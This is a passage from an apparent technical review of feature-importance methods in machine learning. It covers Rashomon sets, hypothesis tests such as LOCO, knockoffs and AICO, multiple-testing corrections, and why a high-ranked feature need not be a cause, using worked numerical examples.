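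The intervals are valid for one feature at a time and don't directly cover ranks. An analyst could still order the features by widening the intervals until they hold for all features at once. For twelve features, this means extending each interval from 1.96 to about 2.87 standard errors on either side, then ordering only the features whose intervals don't overlap. Two other limits are harder to avoid. If a feature is irrelevant, its true score is zero and the usual normal approximation fails, so Whitehouse and colleagues suggest a minimum width, which makes the interval too wide rather than too narrow. The theory also requires that every combination of values created by mixing two cases be possible in reality. Data that record both sex and pregnancy violate this, because mixing two cases could produce a pregnant male.

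### Equally accurate models with different rankings

The fourth source of instability can remain after an analyst has scored one model very precisely. In the paper on the two cultures, Breiman called it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A Rashomon set contains all models of a given class whose loss is close to the best. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, define it by a tolerance ε:

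loss of the model ≤ (1 + ε) × lowest loss in the class

The three-feature example shows how much rankings can differ within such a set. The true equation was Y = X1 + X2 + 0.7·X3 + noise, where X1 and X2 had a correlation of 0.9. Let the noise have variance 1 and let ε be 5%. Three linear equations in the Rashomon set have these permutation importances:

| Equation | Average loss | X1 | X2 | X3 |
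|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 + 0.7·x3 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.7·x3 | 1.05 | 4.35 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 0.7·x3 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 4.35 | 0.98 |

X1 and X2 are so similar that moving weight from X2 to X1 barely changes the predictions, but it drops X2 from a tie for first place to last. In 2019, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed reporting the lowest and highest importance of a feature across the Rashomon set, a range they called model class reliance. Among linear equations with a loss of at most 1.05, this range is 0.55 to 4.35 for X1 and 0.67 to 1.29 for X3, so X1 ranks above X3 in some of these equations and below it in others.

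The width of such a range depends on the tolerance, which the analyst chooses. With 100 test cases, a tolerance of 5% is reasonable here, because the standard error of the difference in loss between the first two equations is about 0.045, nearly as large as the difference. With 1,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.014, so the first equation clearly predicts better, and keeping the other two would exaggerate the uncertainty. The same tolerance can also admit very different numbers of models for different data sets. Arslan and colleagues found that 16% was just enough to admit ten trees for one data set but admitted more than a million for another.

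The Rashomon set changes with the sample. The Rashomon importance distribution, a method from 2023, therefore resamples the data many times, finds the Rashomon set for each resample, and combines the importance scores of all these models into one distribution. This distribution shows how importance varies with both the training data and the choice among good models. The method requires a list of the good models, which can be produced only for certain classes of model. Even with ten yes-or-no features and trees at most four questions deep, a Rashomon set can contain more than 10¹² trees.

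Arslan and colleagues made this more practical with an algorithm that produces the trees in order, best first, so the analyst can stop at any point. They used it on 29 data sets to compare the feature ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from the best 10,000, and repeated the comparison on 20 resamples of each data set. To score a feature's importance, they removed it, searched for the best trees again and measured the loss in performance. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

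For a diabetes data set, τ was 0.71, which means that about 86% of pairs were in the same order in both rankings if there were no ties. For a bank's marketing data, τ was −0.22, so more pairs were in opposite orders than in the same order. Only 5 of the 29 data sets had a τ of at least 0.7. The ranking from the best 100 trees was much closer to the ranking from 10,000 trees, with τ at least 0.7 for 17 data sets and 0.64 for the bank data.

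These figures understate how reliable the top of the ranking was. A tree at most four questions deep can contain only 15 questions, and the researchers also penalized large trees, which limits how many features a tree can use. Features that the best tree doesn't use all tie at zero, because removing them leaves the tree unchanged, and τ covers the whole ranking, including these ties. The top five features were more stable. In 19 data sets, the top fives from the single best tree and the 10,000 trees overlapped by at least 0.8 on average, where 1 means identical. For the bank data, the overlap was only 0.4. The study measured agreement between rankings, not accuracy, because nobody knows the true order of these features.

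### How the lasso chooses between similar features

The lasso is a form of linear regression that often produces short lists of important features. It minimizes

½ × average squared error + λ × (|b1| + |b2| + …)

where the b's are the coefficients and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. If two features are near copies, the coefficient pairs (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) have the same penalty and almost the same error, so small accidents in the sample decide which feature stays. The economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Jann Spiess made this point in 2017.

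A feature's absence from a lasso model is poor evidence that it is unimportant, particularly when the sample is small and another feature is highly correlated with it. Suppose two standardized features have a correlation of 0.99, each has a true coefficient of 0.5, the noise has variance 1, and the lasso penalty λ is 0.5. The lasso drops one of them whenever their sample covariances with the outcome differ by more than about 0.005. With 200 cases, the standard error of that difference is 0.01, so the lasso drops one in about 62% of samples. The remaining feature, equally likely to be either one, gets a coefficient of about 0.5, and the predictions are nearly the same whichever it is. With 20,000 cases, the standard error falls to 0.001, and the lasso almost always keeps both.

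In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice names the more general mistake of using a model built for prediction to explain something without considering the tradeoffs. This goes wrong because such models are often deliberately biased to avoid overfitting, or too complex to interpret. Two models fitted to much the same data can also have different biases, and so point to conflicting explanations even though neither predicts better. The lasso example has both problems, since the penalty reduces the combined coefficient from 1 to about 0.5 and two samples can point to different features.

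Del Giudice illustrates the fallacy with examples from neuroscience and calls it pervasive in scientific applications of machine learning. This doesn't mean that every scientific use of a predictive model is fallacious. An analyst who reports how importance varies across samples and across good models accounts for the second problem but not the first.

### Important variables that nobody measured

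All the methods above consider only the features in the data. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) estimates how important a feature would be in the true function that relates both measured and unmeasured variables to the outcome. Its method, UNIVERSE, gives an interval that contains this importance with a chosen probability, such as 80%.

Suppose the unmeasured variable divides people into two equal groups. The outcome equals x1 in group A and x2 in group B, and both features are independent coin tosses. Within each group, the true function depends only on measured features, so the analyst could have considered it as a model. The model that predicts x1 is always right in group A and right half the time in group B, so its overall error rate is 25%. The same holds for the model that predicts x2. A Rashomon set that includes every model with an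 error rate of up to 25% therefore contains both. Across this set, shuffling x1 raises the error rate by 0 to 25 percentage points. The true importance of x1 is 25 points, because shuffling it makes half of the true function's predictions wrong in group A and none in group B.

In general, the analyst has to supply two numbers that can't be learned from the data. One is the highest loss that any of these group-specific models would have on the whole population. The other, called drift, is how much a model's importance score could differ between its own group and everyone else. UNIVERSE widens the interval by the drift on each side and adds an allowance for sampling error. In the two-group example, the model x1 has an importance of 50 points in group A and 0 in group B, so the drift is 50 points. The interval then runs from −50 to 75 points, which is too wide to be useful. The method is informative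 only if the unmeasured variables change the results only moderately. The guarantee also requires the chosen class of models to contain all the group-specific ones.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the intervals on four real data sets after replacing the outcomes with the predictions of two decision trees, one for each half of the cases. The intervals contained the true importance in more than 80% of runs at every sample size from 100 to 500,000. But they gave the method the correct values of the two unknown numbers, which no analyst with real data would have.

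They also applied it to the credit records of 10,459 people. The best model had an error rate of 29%, and an external credit score was important to every nearly optimal model of the measured features. Even with a drift of zero, this was no longer true once they allowed group-specific models with error rates of 32%, because the set then included a model that does not depend on the score. They conclude that other features could easily replace the score, but the analysis doesn't identify any such feature and shows only that the data don't rule this out.

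### A secure order is still an order of scores

UNIVERSE bounds each feature's importance, not its rank, and even a secure rank would still be specific to one scoring method. Chen and colleagues note that each combination of model and importance measure may define its own true ranking. In the three-feature example, with enough data, the pairwise tests would confirm that X1 and X2 rank above X3 under permutation importance but below it under LOCO.

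A feature can securely rank first without being associated with the outcome. In the example with two blood markers, given enough patients, the tests would rank the measured disturbance first under permutation importance with 95% confidence, although it is unrelated to the disease.

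## Testing whether a feature matters

To find out whether a feature matters at all, an analyst has to test the feature itself rather than its rank. An importance score becomes a test when the analyst states a null hypothesis, knows how the score would be distributed if that hypothesis were true, and uses data that were not used to choose the hypothesis.

The marginal null is easy to test. To check whether wind speed is associated with bicycle rentals, an analyst computes their correlation, then shuffles the wind speeds among the days 999 times and recomputes it each time. If the null is true and the days are independent, the real order is one more random order, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the largest correlation. If it does, the p-value is 0.001. Permutation importance also shuffles a feature's values, but it measures how much this worsens a fitted model's predictions and doesn't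 provide this null distribution.

A plain shuffle can't test the conditional null, because it also breaks the feature's relation to the other features. The methods below deal with this in different ways.

### Refitting without the feature

Lei and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, based a test on LOCO:

1. Split the cases at random into two halves.
2. On one half, train a model f with all the features and a model f_−j without feature j.
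3. For each of the m cases in the other half, compute how much larger the error is without the feature: Δ = |y − f_−j(x_−j)| − |y − f(x)|.
4. Divide the average of these differences by its standard error, s/√m, where s is their standard deviation.
5. Reject the null that the average is zero or less if the ratio exceeds 1.64, for a 5% test.

Suppose that on 400 held-out days, dropping wind speed adds 12 rentals to the average error, and the daily differences in error have a standard deviation of 120. The ratio is 12/(120/20) = 2.0 and the p-value is 0.023.

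A few extreme errors can dominate an average, so Lei and colleagues also offer a test of the median. If the median difference is zero, each difference is positive with probability one half, so the analyst can compare the number of positive differences with the number of heads in 400 coin tosses. This sign test is exact at any sample size. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) finds that inference about the median needs weaker assumptions than inference about the mean.

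The null hypothesis in these tests is about two particular fitted models. It can be false for a useless feature if the model trained with that feature happens to turn out slightly better, or true for an important feature if the learner failed to find its effect.

In *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020) test the risk-based null instead, with almost no limit on the class of models. The analyst has to estimate the best possible prediction functions with and without the feature, but small errors in these estimates barely reduce accuracy, because accuracy is flat near its maximum. With squared loss, a function that typically differs from the best one by 0.1 has an expected loss only 0.1² = 0.01 above the minimum. They therefore obtain valid confidence intervals for features with nonzero importance if the fitting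 errors shrink faster than 1/n^(1/4), where n is the sample size, and some technical conditions hold.

### Why the standard error fails at zero

These intervals are unreliable when the true importance is zero, which is the case a test has to handle. The usual standard error reflects how much the loss difference between the two models varies from case to case. For a feature that matters, this variation approaches a fixed positive value, and the standard error shrinks like 1/√n. For a feature with no importance, the best function with it and the best function without it make the same predictions. As the fitted models approach that common function, the variation and the estimated importance both shrink to zero, the latter at a rate that depends on the learner. The ratio of the estimated importance to its standard error need not follow a normal distribution, so the threshold of 1.64 no longer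 guarantees a 5% error rate.

In *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, Williamson and Feng (2020) describe the same failure for a Shapley-based score. Like Williamson and colleagues, they fix it by splitting the sample and measuring the full model's accuracy on one part and the reduced model's accuracy on another. The two accuracies then vary independently, so the standard error of their difference no longer shrinks toward zero. Williamson and Feng also let the null hypothesis include any importance up to a small amount δ, which the analyst chooses.

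Splitting the test cases between the two models can greatly reduce the test's power. Suppose the noise has variance 1, dropping the feature raises the squared error by 0.05, all variables are normally distributed and there are 1,000 test cases. If both models predict the same 1,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.014 and the estimate is 3.5 standard errors from zero. If each model predicts its own 500 cases, the standard error is about 0.092 and the estimate is only half a standard error from zero. The split test would need about 40 times as many cases to put the estimate 3.5 standard errors from zero.

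Lei and colleagues' test mostly avoids the problem because it treats the two fitted models as fixed, and they nearly always differ somewhat.

### No valid test without assumptions

A test of the conditional null that is valid for every distribution of the data would be preferable to all of these. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no useful test of this kind exists when the other features are continuous. If a test rejects at most 5% of the time under every distribution in which X is independent of Y given Z, it also rejects at most 5% of the time under every distribution in which they are dependent given Z. It does no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. This holds at every sample size, even if the variables are restricted to a bounded range.

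The proof works by encoding one variable inside another. Suppose X affects Y even when Z is known, and one case has Z = 0.314159 and X = 0.27. Appending the digits of X to Z gives 0.31415927, which is almost the same number but now contains X. Once this new Z is known, X adds no information about Y, so the null is true. A test that rejected the null more than 5% of the time on the original data would do the same on the altered data, so it would be invalid. Examining distant decimals could reveal one such encoding, but not all of them.

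This can happen even when the dependent distribution is not close to any conditionally independent one. Shah and Peters prove that some dependent distributions differ from every conditionally independent distribution by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event. But the event varies with the conditionally independent distribution, so no single test can use these differences to detect the dependence.

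The theorem does not cover every case. If Z takes only a few values, such as the four seasons, the analyst can test for independence within each season and combine the results. The analyst can also test conditional independence if the distribution of X given Z is known.

The theorem means that every p-value for conditional association depends on an assumption that excludes cases such as blood pressure being hidden in the tenth decimal of age. That example is implausible, so the theorem is no reason to distrust every test, but the analyst has to judge from knowledge of the subject whether the assumption is reasonable.

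### Multiplying two sets of errors

Shah and Peters's own test, the generalised covariance measure, assumes that two regressions are accurate. The analyst predicts X from Z and Y from Z, and multiplies the two prediction errors for each case to get a product R. The test statistic is

T = √n × (average of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Under the null, the errors are uncorrelated, so their products average zero and T approximately follows a standard normal distribution. The test can work even when both regressions are fairly inaccurate, because their inaccuracies are also multiplied together. With 10,000 cases and errors of variance 1, if each regression is typically off by 0.05 from the true average, T shifts by at most about 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25. If each is off by 0.2, the shift can reach 4, which is enough to reject a true null almost every time.

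Dividing by the standard deviation of the products also corrects a fault in older tests. Let X = Z·N₁ and Y = Z·N₂, where Z, N₁ and N₂ are independent standard normal variables. X and Y are independent given Z, but both tend to be far from zero when Z is. The usual test of partial correlation does not account for this and would reject the true null hypothesis in about 26% of large samples at a nominal 5% level.

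The test has power only if the covariance of X and Y given Z has a nonzero average. In the corridor light example, the covariance of one switch with the light is 0.25 when the other switch is down and −0.25 when it is up. The average is zero, so the test can't detect either switch, even with unlimited data.

### Redrawing the feature

Other tests assume that the analyst knows how the feature is distributed given the others. One is conditional predictive impact, which David Watson and Marvin Wright proposed in 2021 and Burk and colleagues include in their software. It turns conditional permutation importance into a test by recording how much the loss increases for each held-out case when the feature's real value is replaced with a redrawn one. Under the conditional null, the real and redrawn values are interchangeable, so an increase is as likely as a decrease of the same size, even with a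 poor model. A one-sided paired t-test of the average increase is therefore approximately valid.

If the assumption holds, the test can also be more powerful than LOCO, because redrawing doubles the expected score but less than doubles its standard error. In the three-feature example, where X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, with a noise variance of 1 and 100 test cases, the expected increase for X1 is about 2.8 standard errors with redrawing and 2.1 with LOCO.

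The holdout randomization test uses the same assumption but redraws the whole column many times. Its p-value depends on how many redrawn columns predict at least as well as the real one.

Model-X knockoffs, which Emmanuel Candès and colleagues published in 2018, test many features together. The analyst builds an artificial copy of every feature without looking at the outcomes. Swapping any feature with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged. She then trains a model on the originals and the copies together and computes, for each feature,

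W_j = importance of the feature − importance of its copy

A feature that satisfies the conditional null is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of strongly negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many null features are among the strongly positive ones. The analyst selects all features with W_j ≥ t, where t is the smallest positive threshold for which

(1 + number with W_j ≤ −t) / (number with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q

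This keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of null features among those selected, at or below q. If 12 features lie above the threshold and one lies below its negative, the ratio is (1 + 1)/12 = 0.17, so a target of 20% allows all 12 to be selected. Because the rule adds 1 to the numerator, at a target of 5% it selects either at least 20 features or none, which is a drawback when there are few features.

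### Masking the feature

Knockoffs require a model of the joint distribution of the features. Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026) point out in *AICO* that building this model can be as hard as fitting the predictive model. Their test doesn't require a model of the joint distribution or refitting the predictive model. It replaces the feature in each test case with a fixed reference value, such as its average in the training data, and records whether the loss goes up. The null hypothesis is that the median change in loss is zero or less.

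This is again a sign test. With 100 test cases, a 5% test rejects if masking increases the loss in 59 or more. If the loss increases in exactly 58, the test rejects at random with probability of about one quarter, so that the false positive rate is exactly 5% when the true median is zero.

The AICO null concerns one fitted model and one way of masking, so rejecting it does not establish that the feature is associated with the outcome. In the earlier example, the model is x1 − x2, X1 and X2 are identical, and neither is related to the outcome. If all variables are standard normal, masking x1 with its mean of 0 increases the loss in about 65% of cases, so the test rejects the null given enough data. Giesecke and colleagues acknowledge that a feature can violate their null while playing no role in the process that produced the data. A feature can also satisfy the null and still be valuable,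 for example if it greatly improves predictions in 10% of cases and slightly worsens them in the rest.

In the main simulation, 12 of 19 features affected the outcome. In 1,000 runs of a smaller version, with 10,000 training cases and 5,000 test cases, every test found all 12 features every time, so this version is of little use for judging the tests' power. The tests differed in how often they wrongly flagged the seven irrelevant features. At the 5% significance level, the false positive rate was 1.7% for AICO, 5.1% for the holdout randomization test, 6.4% for the conditional permutation test (which shuffles values while preserving relations among features), and 10.3% for LOCO.

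The holdout randomization test therefore had a false positive rate of almost exactly 5%, as a 5% test should. LOCO's excess rejections may not be errors under its own null hypothesis, because two separately trained networks differ by chance and one may really predict slightly better. In a harder problem with a yes-or-no outcome and 500,000 test cases, LOCO rejected the null for irrelevant features in 33 of 70 trials, and AICO did so in 4.

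AICO's false rejections were rare overall but concentrated in two irrelevant features that had a correlation of 0.85 with each other. In 2,000 runs of the full-sized regression problem, AICO rejected the null hypothesis for these two features 117 and 118 times, but at most twice for any of the other five irrelevant features. Giesecke and colleagues attribute this partly to masking that created implausible cases. The counts fell to 0 and 1 when they averaged several networks and masked each continuous feature with a value predicted from the other features.

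The knockoff comparison is harder to interpret. Over ten runs of the main simulation, a version of knockoffs that assumes normally distributed features made 141 selections, of which 21 (15%) were false. The assumption didn't hold, because some of the features were binary or counts. With only 19 features, the strict rule above could not have selected anything at a 5% target, so the researchers must have used a more lenient one.

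A feature can also have a tiny p-value but a negligible effect. In one run with the yes-or-no outcome, AICO gave the weakest relevant feature a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, but the feature's median effect on the loss was about 10⁻¹⁷.

The main differences between the tests are as follows.

| Test | What the null concerns | Main assumption beyond independent cases | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
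| LOCO (Lei and colleagues) | Two fitted models | Finite variance for the mean, almost none for the median | Effects the learner did not find |
| LOCO (Williamson and colleagues) | The best possible accuracy | The fitted functions approach the best ones quickly enough | Effects that do not improve the chosen measure of accuracy |
| Generalised covariance measure | Conditional association | Two accurate regressions | Covariances that cancel out |
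| Conditional predictive impact | Conditional association | The feature's distribution given the others | Effects the model does not use |
| Model-X knockoffs | Conditional association, for many features | The joint distribution of the features | Effects that are few in number, at a strict target |
| AICO | One fitted model and one mask | A continuous distribution of effects with a single median | Effects confined to a minority of cases |

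Lei and colleagues' test and AICO can work under such weak assumptions because neither tests the conditional null, so Shah and Peters's theorem does not apply to them.

### Choosing the hypothesis from the ranking

All these guarantees assume that the analyst chose the feature before seeing the test data. Suppose instead that she ranks 100 features, none of which matters, and tests the one at the top using the same data. If the 100 tests are independent, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is

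1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994

or 99.4%. The smallest of the 100 p-values will be below 0.007 about half the time. Reporting that one result as if it were the only test would make pure noise look like a clear finding.

One solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/100 = 0.0005. This keeps the probability of any false rejection at or below 5%. With twelve bicycle features, the threshold is 0.0042, so the p-value of 0.023 for wind speed would no longer be significant.

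Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. To control it at level q, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most k·q/m, and rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. Suppose the smallest of 100 p-values are 0.0001, 0.0006, 0.0012 and 0.0019, and the rest exceed 0.03. With q = 5%, the first four thresholds are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015 and 0.0020, so the procedure rejects all four hypotheses, while Bonferroni rejects only one. The guarantee requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version allows any dependence, but its thresholds for 100 tests are about a fifth as large. Burk and colleagues consider controlling the false discovery rate often sufficient for exploration, but recommend controlling the chance of any false rejection when the aim is to confirm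 a finding.

The other solution is to split the sample. The analyst ranks the features on one half and tests only the top-ranked feature on the other half, at the full 5% level. Lei and colleagues illustrate sample splitting with 200 cases and 500 features, five of which affected the outcome. On the first half of the data, the lasso selected all five relevant features and 12 irrelevant ones. On the second half, they computed confidence intervals for these 17 features, correcting for 17 comparisons instead of 500. The intervals for the five relevant features were well above zero, and those for the other 12 were close to zero.

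Splitting the data can make a real effect harder to detect. Suppose one of 100 independent features has a real effect that would be four standard errors from zero in the full data. A one-sided Bonferroni test on all the data detects it 76% of the time. With a split, the feature ranks first in one half about 62% of the time and then passes the test in the other half 88% of the time, so both happen 55% of the time. Splitting is more useful when nobody can count the comparisons, for example because the analyst looked at many plots before settling on a hypothesis.

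The data must also be split only once, unless the analysis corrects for the extra splits. An analyst who tries new random splits until one gives a small p-value is again choosing among many tests. Giesecke and colleagues validly combine five splits by taking the smallest of the five p-values and multiplying it by five. Averaging scores over repeated splits needs a different correction because the training sets overlap. Burk and colleagues offer a corrected t-test. For 25 splits that each train on 90% of the data, its standard error is almost twice that of the ordinary formula.

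Testing subgroups also increases the number of tests. Giesecke and colleagues applied AICO to the records of 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan. At the 1% level, nine of the 23 features were significant predictors of default: six monthly repayment records, marital status, sex and age. Education was not significant overall. Its p-value was about 0.012 among single people, and the test did not reject the null hypothesis among married people. Giesecke and colleagues take this as evidence that education is informative for unmarried borrowers. The evidence is weak, because correcting for the 23 features alone would require a p-value below 0.0022. A significant result in only one group also doesn't show that the groups differ.

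### A correct rejection and a wrong theory

Even a valid rejection supports a theory only if the features measure what the theory is about. Suppose the outcome depends on a single trait T, such as a person's long-run blood pressure:

Y = T + noise

where T and the noise each have variance 1. The analyst has only a single reading, M, which equals T plus measurement error. Its reliability, the share of its variance that comes from T, is 0.7, so its variance is 1/0.7 = 1.43. She also has a second feature,

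X = 0.5·T + noise

with noise of variance 0.75, so that X has variance 1. X has no effect on Y. In a regression of Y on M and X, its weight is nevertheless

w_X = (1.43 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1) / (1.43 × 1 − 0.5²) = 0.18

X gets this weight because it carries information about the part of T that M does not capture. With 1,000 cases, the weight is about 4.6 standard errors from zero.

The null of no conditional association given M is false, so the test correctly rejects it. But the rejection doesn't show that X matters beyond T, because the analyst controlled for M, a noisy reading of T, and not for T itself. More data would only make the p-value smaller. Better measurement reduces the weight, to 0.06 with a reliability of 0.9 and to zero with perfect measurement. Switching to another test in the table doesn't help, since it would also use M instead of T.

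Measurement reliability also affects how features rank. Suppose A and B are independent traits with variance 1, and Y = 1.2·A + B + noise. If the reliability is 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, measured A explains 1.2² × 0.5 = 0.72 units of the variance in Y, and measured B explains 0.90. B ranks first even though A has the larger effect.

### When a predicted order tests a theory

Researchers sometimes use a theory to predict that feature A will outrank feature B, and count it as support for the theory if it does. How strong that support is depends on how likely the same result would be if the theory were false. Two features are rarely exactly equal in importance, so with enough data one will reliably outrank the other, and a worthless theory has about a 50% chance of predicting which. The psychologist Paul Meehl made a similar argument in 1967 about theories that predict only the direction of a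 difference.

Suppose A has a 90% chance of outranking B if the theory is true and a 50% chance if it is false. If A does outrank B, the odds in favor of the theory rise by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so a probability of 20% rises to 31%. Suppose instead that A has a 90% chance of ranking first among twelve features if the theory is true, and that all twelve are equally likely to rank first if it is false. If A ranks first, the factor is 0.9/(1/12) = 10.8, and the probability rises from 20% to 73%.

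That calculation holds only if A has no other advantage. Temperature might rank first just because it is correlated with season and month, since permutation importance favors correlated features in flexible models. Predicting that temperature will rank first then barely tests the theory, because that result is likely whether or not the theory is true. The researcher also has to name the scoring method in advance. In the three-feature example, a researcher who could choose between permutation importance and LOCO afterwards could confirm either order of X1 and X3.

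A predicted order is a more demanding test when the known biases work against it. Suppose again that A and B are independent and have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, and that a theory predicts that A has the larger effect. If measured A still explains more variance than measured B, A's effect must be more than √(0.9/0.5) ≈ 1.34 times as large as B's, so differences in measurement can't account for the result.

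## Why a high rank does not show a cause

Changing a feature may not change the outcome, even if the feature's association with the outcome is real, plenty of data support its rank and the analyst measured it accurately. Carriero and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated patients. They wrote the causes into the simulation, so they could compare the ranking with those causes.

The simulation combines the confounder, mediator and collider from the earlier kidney examples. High blood pressure, age and diabetes cause the disease directly, smoking acts only through blood pressure, and insulin has no effect on it. The data cover only hospital patients and omit diabetes. The four features are smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescription.

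Carriero and colleagues trained a boosted tree model on 20,000 patients and tested it on 100,000 others. Its AUROC was 0.80, which means that if we pick one patient with the disease and one without at random, the model has an 80% chance of giving the higher risk to the patient with the disease. Its predicted risks also matched the observed rates well. They ranked the features by their SHAP values. Insulin was the strongest predictor, smoking came last, and the model predicted lower risks for older patients. Interpreting these results as causal would lead to wrong conclusions about all three features.

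### Insulin, smoking and age

Insulin ranks first because the data do not include diabetes, which leads to both insulin prescriptions and kidney disease. Without that column, an insulin prescription is the best available sign of diabetes. A hospital that stopped prescribing insulin would not prevent kidney disease and would probably harm its diabetic patients. If the data had included diabetes, insulin would probably have had little importance, so its rank depends on which other columns are in the data.

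Smoking is a real cause, but it acts through blood pressure, which is also in the model. Suppose that 60% of smokers and 30% of nonsmokers have high blood pressure, and that kidney disease develops in 20% of people with high blood pressure and 5% of the others. The risks are then

nonsmokers: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%

smokers: 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%

Yet among people with high blood pressure, smokers and nonsmokers have the same risk of 20%. Once a model includes blood pressure, smoking can't improve its predictions. Smoking's low score correctly reflects that it has no direct effect here, meaning no effect except through blood pressure, but the score is a poor guide to what would happen if people had never smoked.

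More flexible learners don't solve this problem. In *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, Vowels (2022) simulated a task with nine variables and found that random forests and neural networks gave low importance to some variables that were critical to the causal system and highly correlated with the outcome. Vowels attributes this to how regression interacts with the causal structure, rather than to a defect in the scoring methods.

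The sign for age is wrong because the data include only hospital patients. In a hypothetical population, 100 of 1,000 younger people and 200 of 1,000 older people have kidney disease. Half of the younger people with the disease are in hospital, as are 5% of those without it. Older people have many other reasons to be in hospital, so 60% of those with the disease and 40% of those without it are there. The hospital then holds 95 younger patients, of whom 50 (53%) have kidney disease, and 440 older ones, of whom 120 (27%) have it. Older people are twice as likely as younger people to have the disease in the whole population, but about half as likely among hospital patients.

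Carriero and colleagues point out that the negative relation correctly describes the hospital's patients, and that a model for similar hospitals could well include it. A surprising sign is therefore weak evidence that a model works badly, and equally weak evidence that aging protects the kidneys.

The simulation shows that a good model can produce these errors, but it doesn't show how common they are in practice. Its designers could explain each error because they had four features and knew every cause. An analyst with hundreds of features and only partly known causes usually can't tell which ranks reflect causal effects.

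### Effects of the outcome as features

A feature can also rank high because the outcome causes it. *Reflection on modern methods* (Arnold, Davies and colleagues, 2020) discusses a published model that predicts blood clots in cancer patients. From 20 candidate features, its developers kept two, the site of the tumor and the concentration of D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood only after clotting has started. D-dimer is a marker of clots and doesn't cause them, so a drug that only removed it from the blood wouldn't prevent clots.

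Such features can also push real causes down the ranking. Suppose that

Y = 0.6·A + noise

where A and Y have variance 1, so that the cause A explains 36% of the variance in Y. Now add a feature E, which is Y plus measurement error with a variance of 0.25. The best model with both features explains 82% of the variance. The LOCO score is 0.46 for E and 0.02 for A, whereas without E in the data, A would score 0.36. The effect of A on Y is the same in both analyses.

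Hospital records contain many features of this kind. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the diagnostic codes from 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital to predict which patients died during the same stay. Three kinds of model reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98. The top-ranked code was palliative care in the random forest and a do-not-resuscitate order in the boosted trees. Both codes mostly reflect a judgment that the patient is dying, and staff finalize diagnostic codes only after the stay ends. Superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th in the boosted trees, perhaps because clinicians record minor problems when a patient is stable.

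Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 prediction studies that used versions of the same database. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current stay, 37 used these codes as features, even though the database's documentation warns against it. The review covers only one family of databases, so the rate elsewhere is unknown.

In extreme cases, a highly ranked feature is part of the outcome's definition. The review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* describes many models that identify chronic kidney disease from laboratory values that doctors use to define or stage it. A high rank for such a value mainly reflects the definition. *Label leakage unmasked* finds the same problem in autism screening, where models predict a label from the answers to a questionnaire whose score determines that label.

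### Large effects with low ranks

Suppose that none of these problems exists, because an experimenter assigns the features at random. The ranking can still put the features in a different order from their effects. Let

Y = 10·A + B

where A is 1 in one case in a thousand and 0 otherwise, and B is independent of A with variance 1. Switching A on raises the outcome by 10, while raising B by a full standard deviation raises it by 1. The variance that A explains is

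10² × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.1

compared with 1 for B. B therefore scores ten times as high as A under permutation importance, LOCO and SAGE. If A occurred in half of all cases, it would explain a variance of 25 and rank first. The order changes when A occurs in about 1% of cases, although its effect is always the same.

Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025), in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, prove a general version of this. They assume that there is no unmeasured confounding and that the score uses the true regression function. For a yes-or-no feature with the same effect on everyone, permutation importance is then

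2 × p × (1 − p) × effect²

where p is the share of cases that have the feature. A score of this kind combines the size of an effect with how much the feature varies in the population. In a town where everyone smokes, smoking would have an importance of zero for every disease.

Squaring the effect also removes its sign. Suppose half of all patients, chosen at random, receive a treatment that raises the outcome by 2 in some people and lowers it by 2 in equally many others. Suppose also that the other features show who belongs to which group. The treatment's average effect is zero, but its permutation importance is 2 × 0.25 × 4 = 2. Khan and colleagues consider it an advantage that the score detects a treatment that matters even when its average effect is zero. But someone deciding whether to give the treatment to everyone could not learn from the score whether that would help.

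The problem is older than machine learning. In 1986, Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui criticized the use of standardized regression coefficients and correlations as measures of effect. A standardized coefficient is the effect multiplied by the feature's standard deviation and usually divided by the outcome's standard deviation. Before that division, the values are 0.32 for A and 1 for B.

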